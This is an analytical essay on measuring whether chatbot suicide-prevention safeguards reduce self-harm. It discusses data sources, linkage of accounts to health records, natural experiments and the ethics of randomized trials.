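No company has published the rate of self-harm among flagged users, so the 2% is a guess, but survey data suggest it is reasonable. In 2023, 0.6% of American adults reported a suicide attempt, about an eighth of the number who reported serious thoughts of suicide. If half of those attempts led to hospital treatment, the yearly rate among adults with serious thoughts would be about 6%. A flagged group would have a 2% rate if a third of its members faced that risk and the rest, mostly false flags, faced almost none. If the true rate were 1%, each group would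 need about 600,000 people.

OpenAI probably has enough users for this. It reports more than 900 million weekly users, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). If OpenAI's 0.15% figure still applies, about 1.35 million of them would qualify. If a tenth of those live where researchers can use hospital records, one week would supply 135,000 people. Reaching 600,000 for two groups would take at least five weeks, and longer if many of the same people appear every week.

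### Watching which apps people open

Unlike health records, a device panel can show where a user went after leaving a chatbot, because its members' phones record which apps they use. The largest published example for young people comes from Aura, an American company that sells parents an app for monitoring their children's devices. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Aura's data on 6,488 people aged 4 to 17 from September 2024 to April 2025.

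About 32% of them had used a generative AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17. ChatGPT had 1,632 users, PolyBuzz 172 and Character.AI 128. Seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users advertised companionship.

The researchers had an average of 141 days of data per child, enough to see someone switch from one app to another. They also recorded when apps were used, and 811 of the young people had used an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. If a parent set quiet hours on ChatGPT, data like this could show whether the teenager then opened PolyBuzz.

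A panel of this size would be good at measuring displacement after a major restriction. The published data end seven months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. If a later panel also had 128 users and 30% of them moved to another companion app, it would measure that share to within about eight percentage points. But it would be far too small to study suicidal users. If OpenAI's 0.15% applied to these teenagers, at most two or three of the 1,632 ChatGPT users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in any week.

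The panel also misses some chatbot use. For most apps, it counts only time spent typing on Aura's keyboard, which the family has to switch on, so it leaves out time spent reading. It also doesn't record use on a school laptop or a friend's phone without Aura's app. Maheux and colleagues argue that using data from every eligible family, without asking each one to join the study, removes self-selection. This removes bias from who agrees to take part, but not from who buys a monitoring app. Children who know that their parents monitor them may be more careful about what they type. The researchers knew only each child's year of birth and, for a fifth of them, the state, so they couldn't adjust the results to match the national population.

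### Donated conversations

Chat logs can show what people said, and researchers can get them from users without a company's help. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their rights under European privacy law to get their ChatGPT histories and donated them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories and calls the result a convenience sample.

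People who donate chat logs can differ from other users in ways that matter here. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compared 237 people who donated Character.AI logs with survey participants who didn't. After adjustment for other differences, each extra point on a scale of how much people disclosed to chatbots was associated with 46% higher odds of donating, and each extra point of well-being with 17% lower odds. The paper's text describes donors as using the chatbots more intensively, but its regression shows less intensive use.

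Logs from unhappier, more open users would probably exaggerate how often people talk about suicide and make concealment look rarer than it is. But participants could also remove sensitive passages before donating, which would have the opposite effect, so it is hard to tell which way the final sample is biased. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for who donated, but its equation for predicting donation included only age, gender, relationship status and length of use, and left out well-being and disclosure.

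*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found much smaller differences. Donors had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and non-donors 0.259. But both groups came from people already selected as established ChatGPT users, and donors were twice as likely to be American as the study's original 2,500 survey participants (48% against 24%). Similar amounts of use also don't show that donors and non-donors were equally willing to hand over a conversation about suicide.

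Even a representative sample would need to be very large. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, researchers would need logs from about 670,000 weekly users to find 1,000 who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent that week.

Researchers can find serious cases faster by looking for people who report harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 such users and confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of the messages. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Logs like these can show how a conversation went wrong but not how often that happens, because the researchers recruited people who felt harmed, many through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

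To follow displacement, researchers would need donors to share their activity on several services. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used data from 212 people in India who each donated their ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube histories. Such histories could show whether someone who received a crisis referral then searched for a therapist or a forum, or made no related search. They would not show a move to another chatbot unless the donor shared that history too.

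### Searches and public posts

Aggregate search data are available within days and cover far more people than any panel. Google Trends reports a search's popularity as a share of all searches, so the figure can fall because people are searching more for other things. It can also fall because people who once used a search engine when in distress now use a chatbot.

Public posts can give an early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using the chatbot for mental health support or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

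But people tend to post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about programming became rarer, possibly because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. A fall in posts about emotional support could likewise mean that the practice had become too ordinary to mention.

### What European researchers can request

The European Union's Digital Services Act may give researchers access to some of the companies' data. Article 40 requires very large online services to share data with researchers who study risks to the public, including serious harm to mental well-being. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first major chatbot the law reached. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

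The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains the two routes to data under Article 40. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, which excludes private chats. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, but only for researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They may study how well a company's safeguards work.

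The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, so it is unclear whether it covers ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging. But they see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible and expects its effects to depend on how regulators apply it.

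Researchers who want to evaluate safeguards might do best to ask OpenAI for daily flag counts for each version of its detector, the dates when it changed a threshold, and the results of its internal experiments. This data would help separate changes in detection from changes in users, and it would expose much less private information than conversations would. The *FAQs* support such a request, since they say that companies should list data about their safeguards and provide records of changes.

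The process has produced very little so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported in September, from a conference talk, that regulators had approved none. One team applied for TikTok data the day the application portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected almost four months later. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) says the application failed on five of seven points, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests.

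A regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the company, and can extend that deadline. An application about ChatGPT filed in early January 2027 might therefore not reach OpenAI until late April or later. Researchers also have to apply separately for each service, and they can't use Article 40 for chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated. If a user leaves ChatGPT for a small companion app, researchers could at most use the law to get data showing that the user left.

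### Linking accounts to health records

Linking chatbot accounts to hospital or death records would show what happened to flagged users even after they left the service. Researchers can do this without showing the company medical records or telling hospitals who was flagged.

1. The company lists the users its detector flagged during a fixed period before the safeguard began. It gives each a random study number and notes who later received the safeguard. No chat text leaves the company.
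2. The company and the health agency put names, birth dates and contact details into the same format.
3. Both scramble these details with the same secret key. A common method breaks each name into pairs of letters and converts the pairs into a pattern of ones and zeros, so that similar names produce similar patterns.
4. An independent linkage center, which doesn't have the key, compares the patterns and decides which records belong to the same person.
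5. The company sends each user's study number and safeguard status to a secure research facility. The health agency sends the outcomes under matching study numbers.
6. Analysts work inside the facility and can take out only group totals, with very small numbers removed. The linkage center then deletes its files.

Step 3 uses letter pairs because ordinary scrambling would turn "Smith" and "Smyth" into unrelated codes. Each name has four pairs, and the two names share "sm" and "th". The usual similarity score is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names, or 4/8 = 0.5. The center combines such scores with birth dates and other details before it accepts a match.

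Chatbot accounts are harder to match than hospital records. The ChatGPT files that users obtained for *Bowling with ChatGPT* included names, phone numbers and email addresses, but people can give a nickname, a false age or an address they use nowhere else. If the center misses a fifth of hospital visits in both groups, the comparison is still fair but needs about a quarter more people. Missing a larger share in one group is more dangerous. Suppose the center finds 90% of visits in the group without the safeguard and 85% in the group with it, because some users removed their real names after alerts began. Self-harm would appear almost 6% lower with the safeguard even if it had no effect. To prevent this, the company should save everyone's details before it introduces the safeguard.

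In countries where hospital data are scattered, such as the United States, researchers could start with death records. The National Death Index, a federal service, already matches lists of study participants to death records for approved health research. A study of deaths would need far more people than a study of hospital visits.

### Consent and the risk of more concealment

Many people would object to a chatbot company using their most private conversations to put them on a list, even if the names were scrambled. Scrambling doesn't fully protect them, because an attacker can sometimes identify common names from how often their patterns appear. Police, insurers or a divorcing spouse's lawyer might also seek the data. American researchers can obtain a certificate that protects them from having to hand over participants' identities, but it will only reassure users who know about it and trust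 it.

Asking permission respects users but changes who is in the study. If 30% agreed, researchers would have to ask two million people to get 600,000, and those who most feared hospitals would probably be especially likely to refuse. Inviting only flagged users would also reveal to them that the company had flagged their conversations. The company could avoid this by asking all users when they sign up, but few would be thinking about suicide at that point or understand what they might later reveal.

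An ethics board can waive consent when a study poses minimal risk and researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. Maheux and colleagues received such a waiver for app-use data that didn't identify anyone. Matching named people's suicidal conversations with their hospital visits would be much harder to describe as minimal risk.

More detailed privacy choices might help. In a Swiss experiment described in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 people donated their conversations with a research chatbot. A dashboard with detailed privacy options didn't change how many donated, but people used it to limit the purpose, storage and retention of their data. Many didn't regard their anonymized questions as personal, so the high donation rate is weak evidence of how people would treat a conversation about wanting to die.

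Linking chat records to hospital files could itself lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. A fifth of the adults in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If they read that ChatGPT's records were being matched with hospital files, some would stop mentioning suicide, however good the encryption. If only 2% of the people in OpenAI's weekly estimate did so, that would be 24,000 people a week, some of whom might otherwise have received useful advice or a referral.

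The company could keep the comparison fair by announcing the linkage to everyone several months before the safeguard starts, so that any fall in disclosure affects both groups. This wouldn't help the people whom the announcement discouraged from disclosing. Researchers could avoid deterring anyone during the study period by using only conversations from before the announcement, but those users wouldn't have known that their conversations might be linked to hospital records. Asking them for permission afterwards would leave out anyone who had died, unless their families could consent for them.

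## Natural experiments and trials that could test a safeguard

Hospital records could show how many flagged users came to harm after a safeguard began, but not how many would have come to harm without it. To estimate that, researchers need a similar group of people who didn't have the safeguard. They can create one by randomly choosing who gets the safeguard, or find one in a natural experiment, where a change made for other reasons affected some people but not others like them.

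No published study appears to have used a natural experiment or a trial to test whether a chatbot safeguard reduces self-harm, or to have measured chatbots' effect on suicide rates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, relies on surveys and tests of chatbots' replies. In one survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected 71 news articles about 36 cases. Neither source can show whether self-harm is more or less common than it would be without chatbots.

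### Chatbot use and depression

The nearest research concerns depression. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, daily AI users scored 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

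The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether AI use or depression came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI causing depression and with depressed people turning to AI. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher for depression than those who used it once a day, which is weak evidence against the idea that more use causes more depression.

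The same team then tried a target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomized trial they would ideally run and use existing data to get as close to it as they can. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) started with 19,099 adults, 15% of whom used AI at least several times a week. They compared the change in these frequent users' symptoms with the change in other people's. The frequent users ended up 0.18 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59, so the difference could easily be chance.

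The top of that interval is below the gap of about one point in the cross-sectional survey, which suggests that AI use didn't cause all of the gap. But only 3,109 people, 16% of those who started, answered the follow-up, and people whose mental health had collapsed may have been especially unlikely to answer. Serious harm to a few people would also barely change the average. If AI had raised the scores of one in 50 frequent users by ten points, the group's average would have risen by only 0.2. Perlis and colleagues accept that they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people. Only one of the questionnaire's nine items is about thoughts of death or self-harm. The surveys also ended in January 2025, before most of today's safeguards existed.

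Even a perfect study of chatbot use would not show whether safeguards work, because it compares using a chatbot with not using one. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 distressed people would seriously harm themselves if they had no chatbot, and 900 would if they had one without safeguards. A good safeguard might lower the number to 850, while a bad one that drove people away might raise it to 950. In both cases the study would show that chatbots help, because the number would still be below 1,000.

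### What national suicide rates can rule out

In May 2026, Omary and Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used national suicide rates to argue against the GUARD Act. This bill in Congress would make every American verify their age before using a chatbot and bar minors from companion chatbots. In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (2026), they point out that the suicide rate began to climb around 2000, then leveled off and fell slightly after 2018 while chatbots were spreading. They argue that if chatbots were an important cause of teenage suicide, the suicide rate should have risen as chatbot use grew.

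Their account of the trend is mostly right. The suicide rate rose by 37% from 2000 to 2018, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so it can't have caused these increases. But most of the plateau also came before ChatGPT, and only data from the years since its launch can be evidence of its effect. In 2023 the country recorded more than 49,000 suicides, the highest number ever, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, although the rate per person was no higher than in 2018.

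National suicide figures could reveal a large effect from chatbots but could easily miss a smaller one. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. About 2,200 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. If 12% of that age group used chatbots for support, started with an average risk of suicide, and saw that risk rise by 20%, there would be about 53 more deaths. The yearly total can vary by about 90 through chance alone. If chatbots had doubled these teenagers' risk, there would be about 260 more deaths, a rise of 12%, which would be hard to miss if nothing else had changed.

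Another change was the opening of the 988 crisis line in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Vishal Patel and colleagues projected earlier suicide trends forward and compared them with actual deaths at ages 15 to 34, Scientific American reports. By the end of 2024 there had been 35,529 suicides instead of the expected 39,901, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. If the crisis line did reduce deaths by 11%, it could have hidden almost all of a 12% rise from another cause.

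National rates therefore make a catastrophic effect of chatbots unlikely, but chatbots could still be causing dozens or even hundreds of deaths a year without visibly changing those rates. Omary and Huddleston cite a study of over 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said, without being asked, that the app had saved them from suicide. But if chatbots were saving very large numbers of young people, national rates should show that too. A flat total could also result from chatbots harming some people and saving as many others.

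The pair are more convincing when they call the belief that restricting chatbots will prevent suicides "closer to a hypothesis than a finding". The same is true of their own suggestion that the restriction would cost lives. Either could be true regardless of how chatbots have affected the national suicide rate so far, because a ban's effect also depends on where the teenagers it shuts out go instead.

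### Staged roll-outs

Patel's team also compared states, which gives a better idea of 988's effect. In the ten states where use of the line grew most, suicides were 18.2% below the projection, according to GV Health News' *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds*. In the ten with the lowest use, they were still 10.6% below it. Much of the national shortfall may therefore have had another cause, or the projection may have been too high. The 7.6-percentage-point gap between the two groups is a more cautious estimate of what heavier use of the line achieved.

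Researchers can use the same logic when a company introduces a safeguard in one place before another. They measure the change in each place and subtract one from the other, which is why the method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the safeguard) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose a company introduces parental alerts in one region in January 2027 and in a second region in 2028. In both regions, researchers compare spring 2026 with spring 2027 to keep the season the same.

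| Per 100,000 teenagers, March to May | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged users, region with alerts | 600 | 400 | −200 |
| Flagged users, region without alerts | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| **Estimated effect on flags** | | | **−180** |
| Emergency visits for self-harm, region with alerts | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| Emergency visits for self-harm, region without alerts | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| **Estimated effect on visits** | | | **0** |

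Emergency visits fell by 4% where there were alerts and by as much where there were none. The company could truthfully announce that 4% fall, along with a one-third fall in flagged users. Displacement and concealment could easily explain the extra fall in flags, but they can't make hospital visits appear to fall.

Even if the last row shows zero, the alerts could have had a modest benefit or caused modest harm. With a million teenagers in each region, the margin of error from chance is about 11 visits per 100,000 in either direction, or 13% of the expected number.

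The method assumes that, without the alerts, visits in the two regions would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can compare the regions' trends in earlier years. If visits were already falling faster in the first region, researchers could mistake that older trend for an effect of the alerts. They can also run the same calculation on something the alerts couldn't affect, such as visits for broken wrists. If those visits also appear to change, the cause is probably something else, such as a new hospital records system.

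News coverage can also distort the comparison. If teenagers in the second region read about the alerts and stopped mentioning self-harm to the chatbot a year before the alerts began there, flags would fall in that region too and the estimated effect would shrink. A company might also start with the region where it is most worried, and an unusually bad year there would probably have been followed by a better one even without the alerts.

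OpenAI has staggered launches, but not by enough to test their effect on emergency visits. It began age prediction in January 2026 and said the European Union would follow "in the coming weeks". It began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide on 18 August, with availability widening over the following weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. A six-week gap would be long enough to measure flags, but to detect a 5% reduction in emergency visits, researchers would need about 15 million people in each group, compared with 1.7 million in a year-long study.

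The Youth AI Safety Institute called the August launch a natural experiment, but its tests covered only what ChatGPT said to invented teenagers. Its testers had to confirm that each account had received the new features, because OpenAI was adding them gradually. To learn what happened to real teenagers, researchers would need OpenAI to tell them which users got the features first.

### Turning 18

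Researchers could also compare users just under 18 with users just over 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that ChatGPT turns off its teen protections by default when it identifies an account holder as 18 or older. Leaving the teen version can also end the link to a parent's account. People a month before their 18th birthday are much like people a month after it, so if the protections reduce self-harm, the rate of self-harm should jump at that birthday. To measure the jump, researchers use a method called regression discontinuity. They plot the rate of self-harm against exact age, fit one line to the months before the birthday and another to the months after, and measure the gap between the lines at the birthday.

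ChatGPT's age estimates are too unreliable for the simplest version of this test, which would assume that everybody has the protections at 17 and nobody has them at 18. OpenAI's system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The error rate is probably higher for 17-year-olds, who behave more like adults than 13-year-olds do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which adults are stuck in teen mode. OpenAI is also still phasing in the automatic switch at 18, so some people keep the protections after their birthday.

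Researchers can allow for this if they know how many people lose the protections. Suppose that 60% of people around 18 use ChatGPT, that 80% of those users have the protections just before their birthday, and that 30% still have them just after. The share of the whole age group with protections then falls by 30 percentage points. If the protections reduce self-harm by 10% among those who have them, self-harm in the whole age group jumps by only about 3%. Dividing that 3% by 0.3 gives the 10% effect among those with protections.

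A jump of 3% would be hard to detect. About 4.4 million Americans turn 18 each year. At the rate for people aged 10 to 24, they would make around 3,850 emergency visits for self-harm in the three months before their birthdays. A 3% jump would add about 115 visits in the three months after, while chance alone could produce a difference of 170. Researchers would need roughly four and a half years of national records for a good chance of detecting the jump, and more to allow for trends with age, and OpenAI would have changed ChatGPT many times by then.

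They must also get people's ages from birth dates in the hospital records, not from the account label. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system's signals may include the general topics people discuss. If late-night conversations about feelings make an account look younger, people whose accounts are labeled 17 will differ in distress from those labeled 18, even when they were born on the same day.

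Other things also change at 18. Americans gain the right to consent to most of their own medical care, and patients move from children's to adult services, where staff may record self-harm differently. Many finish school or leave home within months. An 18-year-old can also open an account with Claude or use the open-ended chat that Character.AI closed to minors. A jump in self-harm could therefore come from new access to other chatbots rather than from losing ChatGPT's protections.

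One remedy is to measure the jump in earlier years too. If visits used to rise by 4% at 18 and now rise by 7%, the extra 3 percentage points are a better estimate of the protections' effect. This works only if nothing else about turning 18 has changed since then, and Character.AI's closure to minors in November 2025 was such a change.

Flag counts would be badly misleading in this design. A teenager who kept quiet because of parental alerts might start mentioning her distress the week after her 18th birthday, and one who had left for another chatbot at 15 might come back. In both cases, ChatGPT's flags would jump at 18 even though no one had become more distressed, making it look as though the protections had been keeping teenagers safe.

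OpenAI could run a cleaner comparison that no outsider could. If its age model gives each account a score, OpenAI could compare accounts just above and just below the score at which the teen version switches on. The people in the two groups should be very similar, and no law depends on that score. Since adults can leave the teen version by proving their age, OpenAI would have to count every account in the group where its first score put it. The result would apply only to people whose age is hard to guess, many of them adults.

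### State laws and outages

American states are passing different chatbot laws. *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026), a guide for parents, describes rules in California and New York. Researchers could use a difference-in-differences study to compare self-harm in those states and others before and after each law took effect. They would have to assume that self-harm trends would have been similar across the states without the laws.

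The most likely problem is that companies offer the same chatbot in every state. If a company satisfies SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, by adding crisis referrals everywhere, a teenager in Ohio gets the same referrals as one in California. Comparing the states would then show no effect even if the referrals saved lives. Before using health records, researchers should send the same test messages from several states and check whether the replies differ.

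A law may also take effect at the same time as other changes, such as new state funding for school counselors. With only one or two states to study, researchers can't average out such coincidences, but they can repeat the calculation for each of the 48 states without a law, as though it had passed one. Chance becomes a less likely explanation if California's change is larger than all 48 of the others, while a change larger than only 5 of them would be unremarkable. A national law such as the GUARD Act would leave no American states for comparison.

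Outages happen suddenly and usually for technical reasons, so their timing is nearly random. If ChatGPT fails for four hours on a Tuesday, researchers could compare the number of contacts 988 receives in those hours with the number in the same hours on other Tuesdays. The line would normally receive about 2,800, give or take 100 by chance. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week is roughly 29,000 in four hours. If a fifth of them were American and 2% of those contacted 988 instead, the line would receive about 115 more contacts, barely enough to notice. Combining ten outages would make such an effect clear, unless most happened at busy times when distress was also higher.

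An outage takes away the whole chatbot, so it tests the effect of using the chatbot, not the effect of a safeguard. The retirement of GPT-4o and Replika's removal of erotic roleplay are also weak tests, because each changed far more than the handling of risky conversations. A failure of the safeguard alone would be more useful. If a software fault stopped crisis banners from appearing for two days while ChatGPT otherwise worked normally, the company could follow the people who should have seen a banner and compare them with people flagged the week before. Such faults must occur from time to time, but no company has published a study of one.

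### Comparing two versions at random

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties because two large groups chosen by lottery will be alike in almost every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Suppose a company wants to compare two crisis referrals. Version A gives the helpline number at once. Version B first acknowledges what the user said, asks what might stop them from calling, and then gives the number. The company randomly assigns accounts its detector flagged in the past to one version or the other, and links both groups to hospital records as described earlier. The analysts who count hospital visits don't know which version each group received.

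They must then count each person in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if that person closed their account the next day. Trial researchers call this the intention-to-treat rule. The invented figures below, which leave out random variation, show why it matters here.

| | Version A | Harmed themselves | Version B | Harmed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the service | 8,000 | 130 (1.6%) | 9,500 | 180 (1.9%) |
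| Left | 2,000 | 80 (4.0%) | 500 | 20 (4.0%) |
| Everyone assigned | 10,000 | 210 (2.1%) | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) |

Version A seems to reduce self-harm by 14% among people who stayed, but it increases self-harm by 5% when people who left are also counted. The apparent reduction occurs because version A drove away more of the people at highest risk. A company that analyzed only the active accounts it can see would choose the wrong version.

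The company should also record flags in both groups. If version A reduced flags but increased self-harm, that would be direct evidence that flags are a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. If flags and self-harm rose and fell together across several such trials, companies would have some reason to trust the count.

Parental alerts are harder to test this way, because hearing about them could also stop classmates who don't have them from confiding in the chatbot, and the trial would then show no difference. The company could assign whole school districts instead, but would need many more people. It could also leave alerts available to everyone and send a random half of families a reminder to link accounts, so no one would lose protection. But if the reminder raised linking from 10% to 20%, a 5% benefit would average only half a percent across the group, and the trial would need about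 a hundred times as many people.

An average result can also hide a benefit to some groups. *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a review of research on young people, describes a phone app called BRITE that did not lower the risk of suicide attempts overall but helped those with recent attempts. Researchers running a chatbot trial should name the groups they will examine before it starts, because checking enough groups afterwards will turn up one that seems to benefit.

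### A precedent in search advertising

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effort with people searching the web. In the first study, an advertisement for the American crisis line appeared 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019 when people typed suicide-related searches. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, and the advertising cost $13.57 per call. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether some of those callers would have rung the line anyway.

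In the second study, in Australia in March 2022, people who clicked reached a website with calming activities, links to services and stories from people who had lived through similar crises. Random assignment was supposed to give half of them a general page and half a page written for their age group. People with experience of suicidal thoughts had helped to design the pages, and different age groups had expressed clearly different preferences. Yet among people whose searches suggested distress without mentioning suicide, 24% engaged with the general page and 20% with the tailored ones. For explicit searches about suicide there was no detectable difference, but only 118 people had clicked.

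The finding is a good argument for trials, because the version that experts and users expected to do better did slightly worse. But the two groups may not have been comparable. The published table lists 2,838 clicks for the general page and 3,392 for the tailored pages, an imbalance that equal random assignment would almost never produce. The advertisements for the two conditions also appeared different numbers of times, so Google's system may have been sorting people before they clicked. On the tailored pages, engagement ranged from 9% among the youngest adults to 25% among the oldest, so a difference in age between the groups could explain the result. A chatbot company should first check that its groups are the expected size.

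Onie and colleagues counted a visitor as engaged if they pressed a help button, downloaded a file, clicked a link to call a service or spent more than two minutes on the site. They did not measure suicidal thoughts or behavior. They suggest that later studies could show such advertisements in some regions and not others to see whether more people seek help and fewer die. The team's next study, *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), again examined engagement, this time with and without explicit mention of suicide, and did not use random assignment.

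### Whether such trials are ethical

The obvious objection to a trial is that it withholds protection from people who may die without it. A company that turned off crisis referrals for half its suicidal users as an experiment would deserve outrage. People in crisis are also poorly placed to consent, and many would feel betrayed to learn that the way a chatbot answered them had been chosen at random.

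The usual reply is that a trial is acceptable when experts don't know which of two options is better and both meet the accepted standard of care. Versions A and B above would both give every user the helpline number. There is also real uncertainty about what works. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* found that none of the treatments tested in the recent large randomized trials it reviewed had reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts, although all were designed to. Nepal and colleagues found that nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, yet newer models repeat it less than the ones they replaced. Companies are already changing how chatbots treat suicidal users, for everyone at once and with no comparison group. Assigning versions by lottery would expose users to the same uncertainty, but researchers could compare the results.

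I find this reply convincing for two reasonable versions of a referral, but it doesn't settle the matter of consent.

The Australian ethics committee let Onie and colleagues proceed without asking participants for consent, partly because the researchers couldn't have asked people before they searched. The committee also decided that the study wasn't a clinical trial, since it didn't measure health. A chatbot trial that counted hospital visits would be a clinical trial, so an ethics board would probably set stricter conditions. Asking all users for consent when they sign up would have the same drawbacks as it does for linking records. Whatever form consent took, an independent committee could monitor the results and stop the trial if one version proved clearly worse.

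A company can often test a new safeguard without withholding it any longer than a normal rollout would. OpenAI already introduces features to some accounts weeks before others. If a lottery decided the order within that same period, the launch would be a randomized trial. But the wait would have to last months for researchers to learn much about self-harm, and the objection to withholding protection grows stronger with every week of delay.

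Some safeguards should not be tested in trials. No ethics board should let a company switch off a chatbot's refusals to give suicidal users dangerous information, because there is too little doubt that refusing is safer. Researchers will have to learn what they can about such safeguards from accidental failures.
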